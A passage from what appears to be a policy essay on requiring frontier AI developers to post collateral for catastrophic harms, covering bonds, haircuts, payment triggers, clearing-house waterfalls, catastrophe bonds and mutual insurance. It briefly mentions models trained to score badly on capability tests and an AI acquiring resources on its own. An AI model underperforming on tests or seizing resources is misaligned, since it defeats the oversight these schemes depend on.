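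Bonds that are too small can still be better than none. In a review of US rules, the economist James Boyd concludes that the rules could be improved but, on the whole, significantly help recover costs, deter pollution and enforce the law.

### Assurance bonds

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that a company post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage its activity might do. The money would earn interest in an escrow account, and the company would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not happened or would not happen. If the damage did happen, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

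The proposal puts the burden of proof on the company. Most rules require a regulator to show that an activity is dangerous, but here the company loses the use of its money until it shows that the activity is safer than people feared. This suits new technologies because the bond gives the company a reason to pay for research in advance. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities Involving Uncertain Future Effects* that an activity without precedent has no past outcomes from which to build a probability distribution, so such research is the only source of information.

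Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested assurance bonding with a computer game. Each player ran a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid a partly random amount for environmental damage after it happened. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond with yearly refunds. In preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond.

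This only weakly supports the proposal. Players always faced the bond second, so they may have done better partly because they had practised. The game also used arbitrary units and didn't model any particular industry, let alone one in which a single accident could cost more than the company is worth.

Nuclear regulators already allow something like a refund. InsuranceNewsNet's *Federal Register Extracts* (2024) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the owners of Michigan's Palisades plant, which was closed at the time, reduce their primary cover from $450 million to $100 million. A regulator can confirm that a reactor has shut down more easily than an AI developer can prove that nobody has a copy of a model it has withdrawn.

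#### When a developer can't afford the worst case

Collateral equal to the worst-case loss may be more than any company has. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy) lists shortage of cash among the main limits on environmental bonds, along with moral hazard and legal restrictions. Anthropic had about $228 billion available after its share sale, so it could in principle post $50 billion for a biological attack, but not $1 trillion for a pandemic. A smaller developer with $10 billion of assets could post neither.

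A bond too large for any developer to post is in effect a ban, and even one that a developer can post is expensive. If a developer pays 5 percentage points more for its money than the escrow account earns (an invented but plausible gap), a $50 billion bond costs it $2.5 billion a year.

Cornwell and Costanza give a partial answer to the objection, using the deposit on a glass bottle. The deposit may not cover the damage from the worst way of disposing of the bottle, but it works if it is large enough to make returning the bottle worthwhile. This is partly because a shop can see that the customer has brought the bottle back. An AI regulator could likewise offer refunds for steps it can verify. The safeguard from the first section costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion accident. If installing it released $5 billion of collateral, the developer would save $250 million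 a year at the same 5% gap, which is more than the safeguard costs, even if no accident ever happened.

The objection therefore rules out using the worst case to set the amount of collateral, but not refunds. Victims of the worst disasters would still need another source of money. The regulator should not gain financially from refusing a refund, so any interest it withholds should go to victims or to research, not to its own budget.

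### A trial schedule for AI developers

An AI schedule needs a measure of size to replace the notional amount in the derivatives schedule, and none of the obvious candidates is good enough alone.

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Roughly follows capability among models of the same age, but better methods let later models do as much with less | Split the training between companies, or train a small model on a large one's answers |
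| Revenue | Shows how widely customers use the models, but misses dangerous models that aren't on sale | Book sales through an affiliate or a cloud partner |
| Users | Works for faults that affect many people, but one user is enough for a biological attack | Sell through resellers, or release the weights so that nobody can count users |
| Measured dangerous capabilities | Closest to the harm itself, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test | Train the model to score badly, or test it without its best tools |

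Revenue is a convenient measure but can be misleading, because a start-up with no customers would post no collateral even if its model were as capable as Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so the derivatives schedule's top rate of 15% would give a seemingly reasonable requirement of about $10 billion.

Measured capabilities are the best basis for setting the amount of collateral, and the computing power used in training should determine which developers must have their models tested. Large training runs are hard to hide, and a low threshold would do little harm, because a developer whose model tested as harmless would post only a small amount. Trout (2025) supports a narrow scope, arguing in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory AI insurance should concentrate on catastrophes and a few major developers rather than be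 spread across routine risks.

#### The rates

The schedule starts with a reference disaster for each peril, which plays the part of the notional amount. The cyberattack costs $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya. The other two costs, $5 billion for autonomous action and $50 billion for biological misuse, come from the earlier invented examples. The rates are also invented:

| Capability level | Meaning | Rate |
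|---|---|---|
| Low | Little more help than existing tools | 2% |
| Medium | Substantial help to skilled people | 10% |
| High | Lets a novice, or the model alone, cause the disaster | 50% |

For autonomous action, where there may be no one asking for help, the levels would describe how much of the disaster the model could cause on its own.

As in the formula for small reactors, a second factor measures exposure. It is 0.5 if only staff and vetted customers can use the model, 1 if the public can use it on the developer's computers, and 2 if anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. The requirement is:

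Collateral = access factor × sum of (rate × cost of reference disaster)

Adding up the amounts for the perils follows the no-offset rule. For each peril, a developer with several models would use the highest level any of them reached and the widest access it allowed to any of them. This prevents it from lowering its figure by pairing a dangerous private model with a harmless public one, but sometimes requires too much collateral.

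#### A worked example

Suppose the illustrative developer's model tests high for cyberattacks and medium for the other two perils, and the public can use it on the developer's computers.

| Peril | Reference cost | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
| Autonomous action | $5 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion |
| Biological misuse | $50 billion | 10% | $5 billion |
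| Total | | | $10.5 billion |

Releasing the weights would double the requirement to $21 billion. If the next model also tested high for biological misuse but stayed on the developer's computers, the requirement would be $30.5 billion.

The models in earlier sections gave these results for the same developer:

| Method | Collateral |
|---|---|
| Trial schedule | $10.5 billion |
| 99% VaR, tail index from 2 to 0.8 | $2.2 billion to $7.5 billion |
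| 99% CVaR, losses capped at $1 trillion | $4.5 billion to $70 billion |
| 99.9% VaR | $7.1 billion to $133 billion |
| Sum of separate 99% CVaRs for three perils | $32 billion |

The schedule's figure falls within two of the three ranges, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the ranges are so wide that most plausible rates would do the same.

#### The probabilities behind the rates

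Each rate in a schedule also implies a probability of disaster. By the CVaR shortcut for rare disasters (average yearly loss ÷ 1%), a rate of 50% matches the 99% CVaR of a disaster expected once in 200 years, 10% matches once in 1,000 years, and 2% matches once in 5,000 years. A regulator should publish these implied frequencies so that critics can challenge them. A regulator that wanted collateral to cover all three reference disasters in full would set every rate at 100% and require $65 billion before any adjustment for access.

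The schedule's advantage is that a developer can calculate its requirement in a minute. Any dispute is also about test results, which experts can examine, rather than the shape of the loss distribution's tail, which nobody has observed.

Tying collateral to test results would also give developers a reason to make their models look less capable, much as the owner of a small reactor has a reason to stay below 100 megawatts. In the example, moving from medium to high for biological misuse adds $20 billion of collateral, which would cost the developer $1 billion a year at the 5% gap. More levels with smaller steps would weaken the incentive, although present tests may be too imprecise to support them. Independent testers should therefore run the tests with full access to the model and its best tools, and repeat them after every major upgrade. An untested model should count as high for every peril.

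Until estimates of frequency and severity improve, a regulator should use a schedule like this as the minimum requirement and let a model's estimate raise that amount but not lower it. Developers could then reduce their collateral by limiting access or removing dangerous capabilities, but not by arguing that extreme losses are less likely.

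## Holding, topping up and releasing the collateral

Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that collects initial margin must be able to use the collateral immediately if the other party defaults. Until then, the bank must keep the collateral separate from its own assets (segregated), so that the other party can recover it if the bank fails.

The rules ban the bank from reusing initial margin, for example by pledging it for a loan, with one narrow exception. The bank may pass on a customer's collateral only once, with the customer's written consent, and only to hedge the trades that the collateral secures. It may reuse variation margin freely.

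A public body that holds collateral for AI victims is unlikely to go bankrupt, but a government short of money might spend the collateral on other things. The law should place the assets with an independent custodian, allow payments only for victims' claims and the cost of handling them, and ban lending the assets to anyone, including the developer.

The custodian could fail too. Cash in a bank account is a debt the bank owes the depositor, and deposit insurance would cover almost none of a $10 billion balance. Bonds that a custodian holds for a client generally remain the client's property, so short-term government bonds are safer than cash for sums this large.

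### Which assets count, and for how much

The margin rules accept assets that the holder could sell quickly in a crisis. A haircut, the percentage taken off an asset's market value, allows for a fall in price before the sale.

| Asset | Haircut |
|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency | 0% |
| High-quality government bonds, under 1 year | 0.5% |
| High-quality government bonds, 1 to 5 years | 2% |
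| High-quality government bonds, over 5 years | 4% |
| High-quality corporate bonds | 1% to 8%, depending on maturity |
| Shares in major stock indices | 15% |
| Gold | 15% |
| Extra haircut if the currency differs from that of the debt | 8% |

Gold worth $1 billion counts as $850 million of collateral. In practice, firms mostly post government bonds and cash, according to the Basel Committee and IOSCO.

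These haircuts assume that the holder revalues the collateral daily, collects more if its value drops, and can sell it within about ten business days. After an AI catastrophe, the developer may have nothing left to add, and the custodian may have to hold the assets for years while courts decide the claims. A 4% haircut is too small for that, because a long-term bond can lose 15% of its value if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The custodian can largely avoid this risk by holding government bonds that mature within a year.

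### Assets that lose value in a catastrophe

Wrong-way risk is the danger that collateral loses value in the same event that creates the need for it. The Basel Committee therefore bans firms from posting securities that they or their affiliates issued. An AI developer's own shares would carry this risk, because a catastrophe could make them worthless just when victims needed the money.

The ban wouldn't be enough for AI, because shares in other technology companies could fall as well. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares in general to fall sharply. A broad stock index that contains many AI companies has the same problem to a lesser degree. Computing chips are worse collateral than shares because they are slow to sell in bulk, and a government order to shut models down would leave few buyers.

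Suppose the illustrative developer posts $10 billion, half in long-term Treasury bonds and half in technology shares. After haircuts of 4% and 15%, the collateral counts as:

$5 billion × 0.96 + $5 billion × 0.85 = $4.8 billion + $4.25 billion = $9.05 billion

If a catastrophe cuts the shares' value by 60% and the bonds hold theirs, the account is worth $7 billion, which is $2.05 billion less than the requirement. A 60% haircut on the shares would have prevented the shortfall, but the developer would then have received credit for only $2 billion of its $5 billion in shares. A regulator could more simply refuse to accept shares.

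#### The PG&E fire victims

Compensation for victims of Californian wildfires has already depended on the share price of the company that harmed them. The power company PG&E went bankrupt after its equipment started several large fires, and agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in its own shares. But the settlement fixed the number of shares rather than their value. The victims' trust received about 477 million shares at $9 each, worth $4.3 billion in total instead of the promised $6.75 billion.

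PG&E's shares then lost about 8% in July 2021, when the company said it might have started another fire, the Dixie Fire, according to Bloomberg's *Fire Victims See PG&E Settlement Burned Up in California Blaze*. The trustee at the time, John Trotter, told KQED's *Will PG&E’s Fire Victims Ever Be Made Whole?* (2021) that the fund was worth about $10 billion. He was paying only 30% of each approved claim because he did not know the final total of claims or what the shares would sell for.

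The shares later recovered, and the American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the trust had just over $14 billion after the last sale, more than the settlement's nominal value. But claims had grown even more. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) awarded $19.57 billion and scheduled its final payment for October 2026, bringing victims' recovery to 71.25% of their awards. If the trust had received $13.5 billion in cash at the start, it could have paid about 69%, ignoring interest, running costs and money from other defendants.

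The shares therefore didn't cause the final shortfall, but they made early payments smaller and exposed the victims to financial risk. Insurance companies and California governments, which had separate settlements with PG&E, avoided that risk by taking cash. Victims of an AI catastrophe could do much worse if they were paid in shares. PG&E survived because California can't do without its largest power company, but an AI developer might not survive.

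#### Promises from the developer

A developer might offer a guarantee based on its own finances instead of posting assets. The wrong-way risk is extreme because the guarantee fails when the developer does. US coal companies have used such guarantees, known as self-bonds, to cover the cost of restoring mined land. *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (Environmental Protection, 2018) reports that, after three large companies that relied on self-bonds went bankrupt, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that Congress consider ending the practice.

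Federal hazardous-waste rules similarly let a company guarantee its own costs if it passes a financial test. Its tangible net worth must be at least $10 million and at least six times the estimated costs. Under the same test, an AI developer would need a tangible net worth of $60 billion to guarantee $10 billion. GAO (2005) rates the test as high-risk because a company's finances can deteriorate quickly, and a company that no longer passes may be unable to buy any other kind of security. An insurer that the developer owns poses much the same risk.

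### Cash, trusts, letters of credit and surety bonds

A developer that must provide real security can set aside its own assets or pay a financial company to guarantee payment. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the regulator a fixed sum on demand. With a surety bond, a specialist company promises to pay if the developer doesn't, and can then try to recover the money from the developer.

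| Form of security | Cost to the developer | Speed of payment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | High, because it ties up the full amount | Days, unless a court intervenes | A bankruptcy court may treat the account as the developer's property |
| Irrevocable trust | High, plus the trustee's fee | Days | The developer may not have paid in the full amount |
| Letter of credit | A yearly fee, and often collateral for the bank | Days | The bank may fail or refuse to renew |
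| Surety bond | A yearly premium, and usually collateral for the surety | Days if the surety accepts the demand, much longer if it disputes it | The surety may fail or find a reason not to pay |

GAO compared the methods and found that those that cost companies least usually pose the greatest risk to the public. It estimated the annual fee for a letter of credit at up to 1% of the amount, or up to $100 million for $10 billion. That estimate is two decades old and is based on waste sites, so banks might well charge an AI developer more.

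The choice also affects what happens in bankruptcy. When a US company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from collecting. In August 2003, a court ordered the chemical company W.R. Grace to repay the Environmental Protection Agency $54.5 million for emergency work at an asbestos site in Montana. Grace had filed for bankruptcy in 2001, so the agency couldn't collect and was still waiting in 2005, while spending about $18 million a year on the clean-up.

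US law exempts derivatives collateral from the automatic stay in bankruptcy, which is one reason a bank can use its margin at once. An AI victims' account would not automatically get that exemption. If the developer had pledged the account but still owned it, the regulator might need the bankruptcy court's permission to pay anyone. Congress could extend the exemption. A state can't change federal bankruptcy law, so it should use an irrevocable trust, which owns the assets and leaves the developer with only a right to any surplus.

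Letters of credit and surety bonds largely avoid the stay as well, because the bank or surety pays with its own money. Under the federal waste rules, that money goes into a standby trust, which the company sets up empty in advance. The EPA also accepts performance bonds, under which the surety can do the clean-up itself instead of paying. No surety could retrieve a stolen AI model, so an AI regulator should accept only bonds that pay money.

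Letters of credit must be renewed, and a bank may refuse just as the developer gets into trouble. The waste rules require the bank to give at least 120 days' notice, and the regulator can draw the full amount if the company doesn't find a replacement within 90 days. An AI rule should copy these terms. It should also limit how much any one bank can guarantee across all developers, because a flaw the developers shared could make every letter fall due at once.

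The safest arrangement is probably an irrevocable trust holding short-term Treasury bonds, with letters of credit from several banks covering less than half of the total. The developer could swap one for the other over time. The margin rules allow such substitutions if both sides agree and the new collateral is worth enough after its haircut.

### What triggers a payment

A derivatives trader can use the collateral it holds when the other side misses a payment, which is easy to verify. An AI catastrophe has no equally clear trigger, so the law must define what releases the money. AI Frontiers describes three possible triggers in its proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money after a defined disaster. The triggers are a court judgment, a measurable event, or combined losses across the industry.

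A court judgment is the most accurate trigger because the court has decided that the developer owes money and how much. It is also slow, so the victims of the 2029 attack in the earlier example would receive nothing until they won in 2033.

Tying payouts to a measurable event can release money within days, but a real disaster may not meet the trigger. Jamaica has bought hurricane cover from the World Bank that pays according to a storm's path and central air pressure. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the current version, which divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with its pressure below the threshold, Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of the cover, with larger payouts for lower pressures.

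Hurricane Beryl caused damage and losses of about 1.1% of Jamaica's GDP in July 2024 (Meenan, *Hurricane Beryl*), and officials declared the whole island a disaster area (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid out only if a storm's air pressure fell to a set threshold. Beryl's pressure stayed just above it, so Jamaica missed a $45 million payment. Hurricane Melissa met the bond's terms in October 2025. An independent firm confirmed the full $150 million payout nine days after landfall, and Jamaica had the money by December (Casualty Actuarial Society, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*).

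Jamaica's cover failed less badly in Hurricane Beryl than it looks, because Jamaica had designed it for rarer and worse storms and had other funds for Beryl, but people harmed by AI might have no other fund.

A good trigger is also harder to write for AI than for hurricanes. One existing cyber bond pays if named cloud services in certain US regions stay down for longer than a set period (Parametrix, 2024). That trigger measures the damage, but not whether an AI model caused it. AI Frontiers suggests a trigger based on the model's behaviour instead, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This kind of trigger doesn't measure the damage. One based on unauthorized access might have released money after the intrusions of summer 2026, when the known losses were small.

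An industry loss index uses an independent agency's estimate of what a disaster cost all insurers together. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but the index would be a poor trigger for AI collateral at present because it leaves out whatever insurers exclude, and many are now excluding AI. It would also miss small disasters. When the data firms Perils and CyberAcuView launched an index for US cyber losses, they had found no single event above $500 million since 2019, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*.

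#### Freezing the money first

AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers. A measurable event would put the money in escrow, and a court would have to confirm liability before anyone received it. AI collateral would already be in a trust, so the event would freeze it instead. The developer could not withdraw assets, swap them or claim a refund until the regulator had investigated.

This works better for collateral than for a catastrophe bond. Investors lose their principal if a bond pays out by mistake, but a developer loses little if the regulator freezes its trust by mistake, because it couldn't spend the money anyway. The regulator can therefore accept some false alarms and set a low threshold for a freeze, perhaps ten deaths or $100 million of damage, with credible evidence in either case that a model was involved.

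The trust should also make early payments, because a freeze alone doesn't help someone who has lost a home or an income. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed to a claims facility that could pay people without a court judgment. Under the White House terms published by the American Presidency Project, the facility's decisions were binding on BP, but dissatisfied claimants could still sue. BP (2010) reports that individuals and businesses had received about $1.2 billion within six months of the accident, counting BP's own earlier payments. BP had accepted responsibility for paying legitimate claims, whereas an AI developer might deny that its model was involved. The law could allow early payments of up to, say, 5% of the account when the evidence is strong, and require that they be deducted from any later award.

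The trustee must also avoid paying the first claimants in full and leaving nothing for the rest. If the account holds $10 billion and claims might reach $25 billion, the trustee can safely pay 40% of each approved claim. If the total turns out to be $16 billion, the trustee can pay another 22.5%. The PG&E trust worked this way, raising the share it paid from 30% in 2021 to 60%, 66%, 70% and finally 71.25%.

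Handling claims costs money too. The PG&E trust spent $46.6 million on overhead in the first half of 2021, when about 380 people worked on the trust. At that rate, overhead is under 1% of the fund a year, but the collateral calculation should include it.

### Raising the requirement after an incident

After an incident, the regulator's estimate of future losses will probably rise just as the developer's revenue, share price and access to loans fall. A large demand for collateral at that point could bankrupt the developer, leaving the victims worse off.

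The margin rules reduce the same problem for derivatives traders by including a period of stress in the data and raising margin gradually.

An AI regulator has no past catastrophe to include, but it could calculate the requirement as if one had already happened. With a clean four-year record, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 0.75 a year. Adding one assumed incident raises it to about 1.2. If a real incident then occurs and the assumed one stays in the record, the bound rises by a third, to about 1.6. Without the assumed incident, the first real one would raise the bound by almost 60%.

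The cushion raises the 99% VaR from the first day. Moving the rate from 0.75 to 1.2 increases it by almost 80% if the tail index is 0.8, and by about a quarter if the tail index is 2.

Gradual increases have a drawback too. Suppose tests show that the illustrative developer's model is far more useful for biological attacks than anyone had thought, and the developer's collateral requirement under the trial schedule rises from $10.5 billion to $30.5 billion. If the developer pays the extra $20 billion in eight equal quarterly instalments, the account will still be $10 billion short after a year, even though the danger is already known.

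The developer can close the gap sooner by reducing the exposure. Limiting the model to staff and vetted customers would halve the access factor and cut the requirement to $15.25 billion, leaving $4.75 billion still to post. A regulator should therefore allow payment in instalments only if the developer restricts the model until it has paid in full. The restriction doesn't help, though, if thieves have already copied the weights.

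#### BP's instalments

After its spill, BP paid $20 billion into a trust in stages: $3 billion at first, another $2 billion in late 2010, and then $1.25 billion a quarter until the end of 2013. Because a subsidiary had set up the trust, the Justice Department insisted that BP secure the unpaid instalments in case something happened to that subsidiary (*Statement of Associate Attorney General Tom Perrelli on Deepwater Horizon Escrow Fund*, 2010). In October 2010, BP pledged up to $17 billion in royalties from other oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico.

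Those fields kept producing oil after the accident. An AI developer's main source of income is its models, and a catastrophe could stop people from using them. Instalments after an AI incident would therefore need outside security, such as a letter of credit the developer had arranged beforehand.

A late top-up might be lost if the developer goes bankrupt. US courts can reverse some payments and pledges made in the 90 days before a company files for bankruptcy, if they favour some existing creditors over others. If a developer added $5 billion for people it had already harmed and filed two months later, other creditors might try to take the money back. Collateral that it posted before the accident would be much safer.

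#### When to recalculate

The margin rules require firms to recalculate whenever their exposure changes, such as when they add or remove a trade. For an AI developer, the equivalent events include a new model, a new finding about what an existing model can do, and an incident. A possible timetable is:

| Event | When the developer must post the extra collateral |
|---|---|
| It releases a new model or widens access to an old one | Before the release |
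| Tests find a more dangerous capability in a model already in use | Within 30 days, or in instalments if it restricts access |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Immediately, from a letter of credit arranged in advance |
| A serious incident occurs | In secured instalments |
| None of these happens within a year | At the annual review |

The deadlines are illustrative, but it makes sense for the strictest one to apply to model releases. A developer that can't afford the collateral for a new model can delay the release, but it can't undo an incident. California, New York and Illinois have passed incident-reporting laws, so regulators there will already receive some of the information they need.

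Developers will dispute some of the new figures. Banks must agree in advance on how to settle disagreements about margin. An AI rule should also require a dispute procedure agreed in advance, and should make the developer post the disputed amount while it appeals. Otherwise, a developer in trouble could avoid posting collateral by disputing the figure.

### When the developer gets its money back

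A bank returns initial margin soon after a trade ends because the trade can cause no further losses. An AI model, however, can cause harm after its developer withdraws it, and the victims may take years to discover their injuries and sue.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, a developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm over the next five years. Victims could sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Suppose a developer released weights in January 2027 and someone used them in an attack in December 2031. Victims who knew of their injuries at once could sue until December 2037. If they sued then and the case took four years, the trust would have to keep collateral to pay them for almost 15 years after the release.

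The bill sets no final deadline for injuries that nobody notices for a long time. If the regulator kept all the collateral until no claim was possible, it might never return any. A staged release is more practical. After the developer withdrew a model, the trust would keep enough for every open claim, plus a share of the original requirement for claims that nobody had yet made:

Amount kept = open claims + (share for future claims × original requirement)

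That share might be 100% for the first three years and then fall by 10 percentage points a year. Six years after the developer withdrew a model with a $10 billion requirement, the share would be 70%, or $7 billion. With $1 billion of open claims, the trust would keep $8 billion and return $2 billion. If open claims were $3 billion or more, it would return nothing.

The share should fall more slowly for models whose weights were published or stolen. For a model that never left the developer's computers, an independent audit of the access logs could justify releasing the collateral faster, although the audit might miss a skilled theft.

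A developer that stays in business will rarely get much cash back, because its newer models will also need collateral. The trust can count money released from an old model towards the requirement for a new one. It should first set aside enough for the old model's possible victims, so that the same money doesn't secure two liabilities.

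## Paying for losses larger than the collateral

At a 99% confidence level, losses will exceed initial margin in about one case out of 100. Derivatives clearing houses plan for that case by keeping a shared fund in addition to the margin they collect from members, and they publish the order in which they will spend the money. Several proposals for AI would add similar layers on top of a developer's collateral.

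### The order in which a clearing house pays

When a member defaults, the clearing house sells or replaces the member's trades. It then covers any loss in an order that traders call the default waterfall. The usual order is:

1. The defaulter's margin
2. The defaulter's contribution to the default fund, which all members pay into
3. Some of the clearing house's own money
4. The other members' contributions to the default fund
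5. Further payments from the surviving members, up to a limit

Suppose a default costs €100 million. The defaulter's margin covers €60 million and its fund contribution another €5 million. The clearing house adds €10 million, and the last €25 million comes from the other members' contributions. A member that supplied 4% of those contributions loses €1 million, even though it did not default.

The defaulter pays first so that traders bear most of the cost of their own risks. The clearing house pays before the surviving members because it sets the margin, and it would have less reason to set it high enough if only other people's money were at stake.

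### Nasdaq Clearing in September 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018, they moved sharply apart. Nasdaq Clearing, the Swedish clearing house for his trades, asked him for more margin, and he couldn't pay all of it. The clearing house declared him in default the next morning and invited four other members to bid for his positions.

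The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

| Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral | Not public | All of it |
| Nasdaq Clearing's first layer of capital | €7 million | €7 million |
| Other members' commodity default fund | €166 million | €107 million |
| Nasdaq Clearing's second layer of capital | About €19 million, across three markets | None |

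Aas's margin had looked cautious because the model allowed for a daily change of about €4 in the price gap, while the largest since 2011 had been €1.60, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). On 10 September, the gap widened by €5.56. That was only about 40% more than the model allowed for, yet the loss used up roughly two-thirds of the members' fund. If the illustrative AI developer's tail index were 0.8, half of the incidents that exceeded its collateral would exceed it by about 140% or more.

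BIS identifies weaknesses in how Nasdaq Clearing set the margin. The calculation used only the previous year's price moves and gave Aas a 50% discount because the two markets usually moved together. It also added nothing for his very large position in a shrinking market. By contrast, when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its London clearing house closed a $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate swaps using only about a third of the margin. Lehman's trades were more balanced, and their market was much larger.

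Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor (about €30 million). Its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) criticizes, among other things, how the clearing house set and checked its requirements for members. Aas was the only individual among the clearing house's commodity members. An AI pool would need to be careful about whom it admits, since one weak member's losses can use up everyone's contributions.

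The surviving members had to replace about 68% of their contributions within days. Statkraft, Norway's state power company, paid €5 million, according to its *EUR 5m to default fund* (2018). Reuters reported that members that didn't pay would have faced default themselves, but all of them paid. The market had 166 members to share the cost, whereas an AI pool might have five.

### Catastrophe bonds

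AI Frontiers proposes that developers raise money for victims by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happens, the company uses the money to pay claims, and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond matures.

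The proposal estimates that the first bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an additional reward of four to six times that amount:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

It then assumes that five developers would each pay $10 million a year, for a total of $50 million. That is 14% of about $357 million, or 10% of $500 million.

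The $10 million payment is the main limit on the size of the bonds. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in under 90 minutes. If each developer paid $1 billion, the same arithmetic would give $35 billion to $50 billion in bonds, but investors probably wouldn't supply that much. The whole catastrophe bond market, mostly for natural disasters, was only around $60 billion in 2025. AI Frontiers expects AI bonds to reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

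Whether the 2% loss rate is reasonable depends on which disasters the bond covers. The illustrative developer has an incident above $1 billion in about 5% of years. If the bond's investors lost all their principal in each of those years, the coupon would be 25% to 35%, and $10 million a year would buy only $29 million to $40 million of cover. To get a 2% loss rate, the bond would have to exclude incidents below $1.6 billion if the tail index is 2, or below $3.1 billion if it is 0.8. For a single bond covering five such developers, those thresholds would rise to $3.5 billion and $23.5 billion.

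Separate bonds would avoid the higher thresholds, but then each developer's victims could draw on only $70 million to $100 million.

The assumed reward for investors is fairly generous. AI Frontiers cites past multiples of roughly two to five. Bond traders usually calculate the multiple by dividing the whole payment for risk by the expected loss, which gives five to seven here. But investors may want more, because an AI catastrophe would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares, which a hurricane rarely does. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but that would also cost money.

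A developer with plenty of cash would probably find it cheaper to post collateral than to buy a bond. At the 5-percentage-point funding gap used earlier, holding $500 million in escrow costs $25 million a year. Expected losses at the 2% rate add $10 million, for a total of $35 million, compared with $50 million to $70 million for the equivalent bond. Bonds are therefore most useful as an addition to collateral, or for a developer short of cash.

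AI Frontiers also argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. That inference is weak, since investors might refuse because they couldn't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues similarly point out that developers know far more than investors do, and that someone has to pay for a costly risk assessment before a bond can go on sale.

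#### Letting the developer choose the trigger

A variant called an AI risk bond would let each developer define the event that costs investors their money. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return if a system looked dangerous or unpredictable. The bond is meant mainly for failures of current systems, such as persistent false answers, and has no proposed dollar amount.

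A regulator should define which catastrophes a bond covers, or at least set a minimum definition, before counting the bond towards a requirement. The argument for leaving the definition to the developer is that outsiders can't list every way an AI system might fail and that investors will penalize vague definitions. But investors also prefer definitions that rarely cost them money. If safe assets return 4% and a bond has a 2% chance of losing everything, even an investor indifferent to risk needs a return of about 6.1%. If the developer narrows the definition until the chance is 0.5%, the required return falls to about 4.5%. The developer and the investors both gain from the narrower definition, while the victims lose cover.

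### A mutual insurer owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual through which frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes, with traditional insurers supplying expertise but not most of the money. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue that such an insurer would also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have an interest in the idea.

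A mutual's fund could take a long time to build up. If five developers each paid in $200 million a year, the fund would take nine years to reach $9 billion, ignoring interest and claims. If a catastrophe happened in the second year, the fund would hold at most $2 billion. For the fund to hold $9 billion from the start, each developer would have to contribute $1.8 billion.

The main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by US nuclear operators. Trout and colleagues consider it critical to the industry's success in regulating itself. But it mainly covers damage to members' own plants and the cost of outages. A separate system covers harm to the public, so the mutual is better evidence that rivals can supervise each other than that they can compensate outsiders.

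Five members are also too few to make yearly losses predictable, and when losses have very heavy tails, sharing them can increase each member's risk. Developers would have to tell competitors about their failures, and they would resist doing so. A member that thought itself safer than the others would want to leave, so the law would probably have to make membership compulsory.

### Making other developers pay the rest

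*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the other frontier developers to pay whatever the responsible developer can't. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

For instance, if a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion, the others owe the remaining $80 billion, with each one's share depending on its estimated riskiness. Four developers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion.

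Friedman suggests basing the shares on a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These inputs measure a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a developer that improved its safeguards without shrinking would owe as much as before, unless the formula also included test results or audits.

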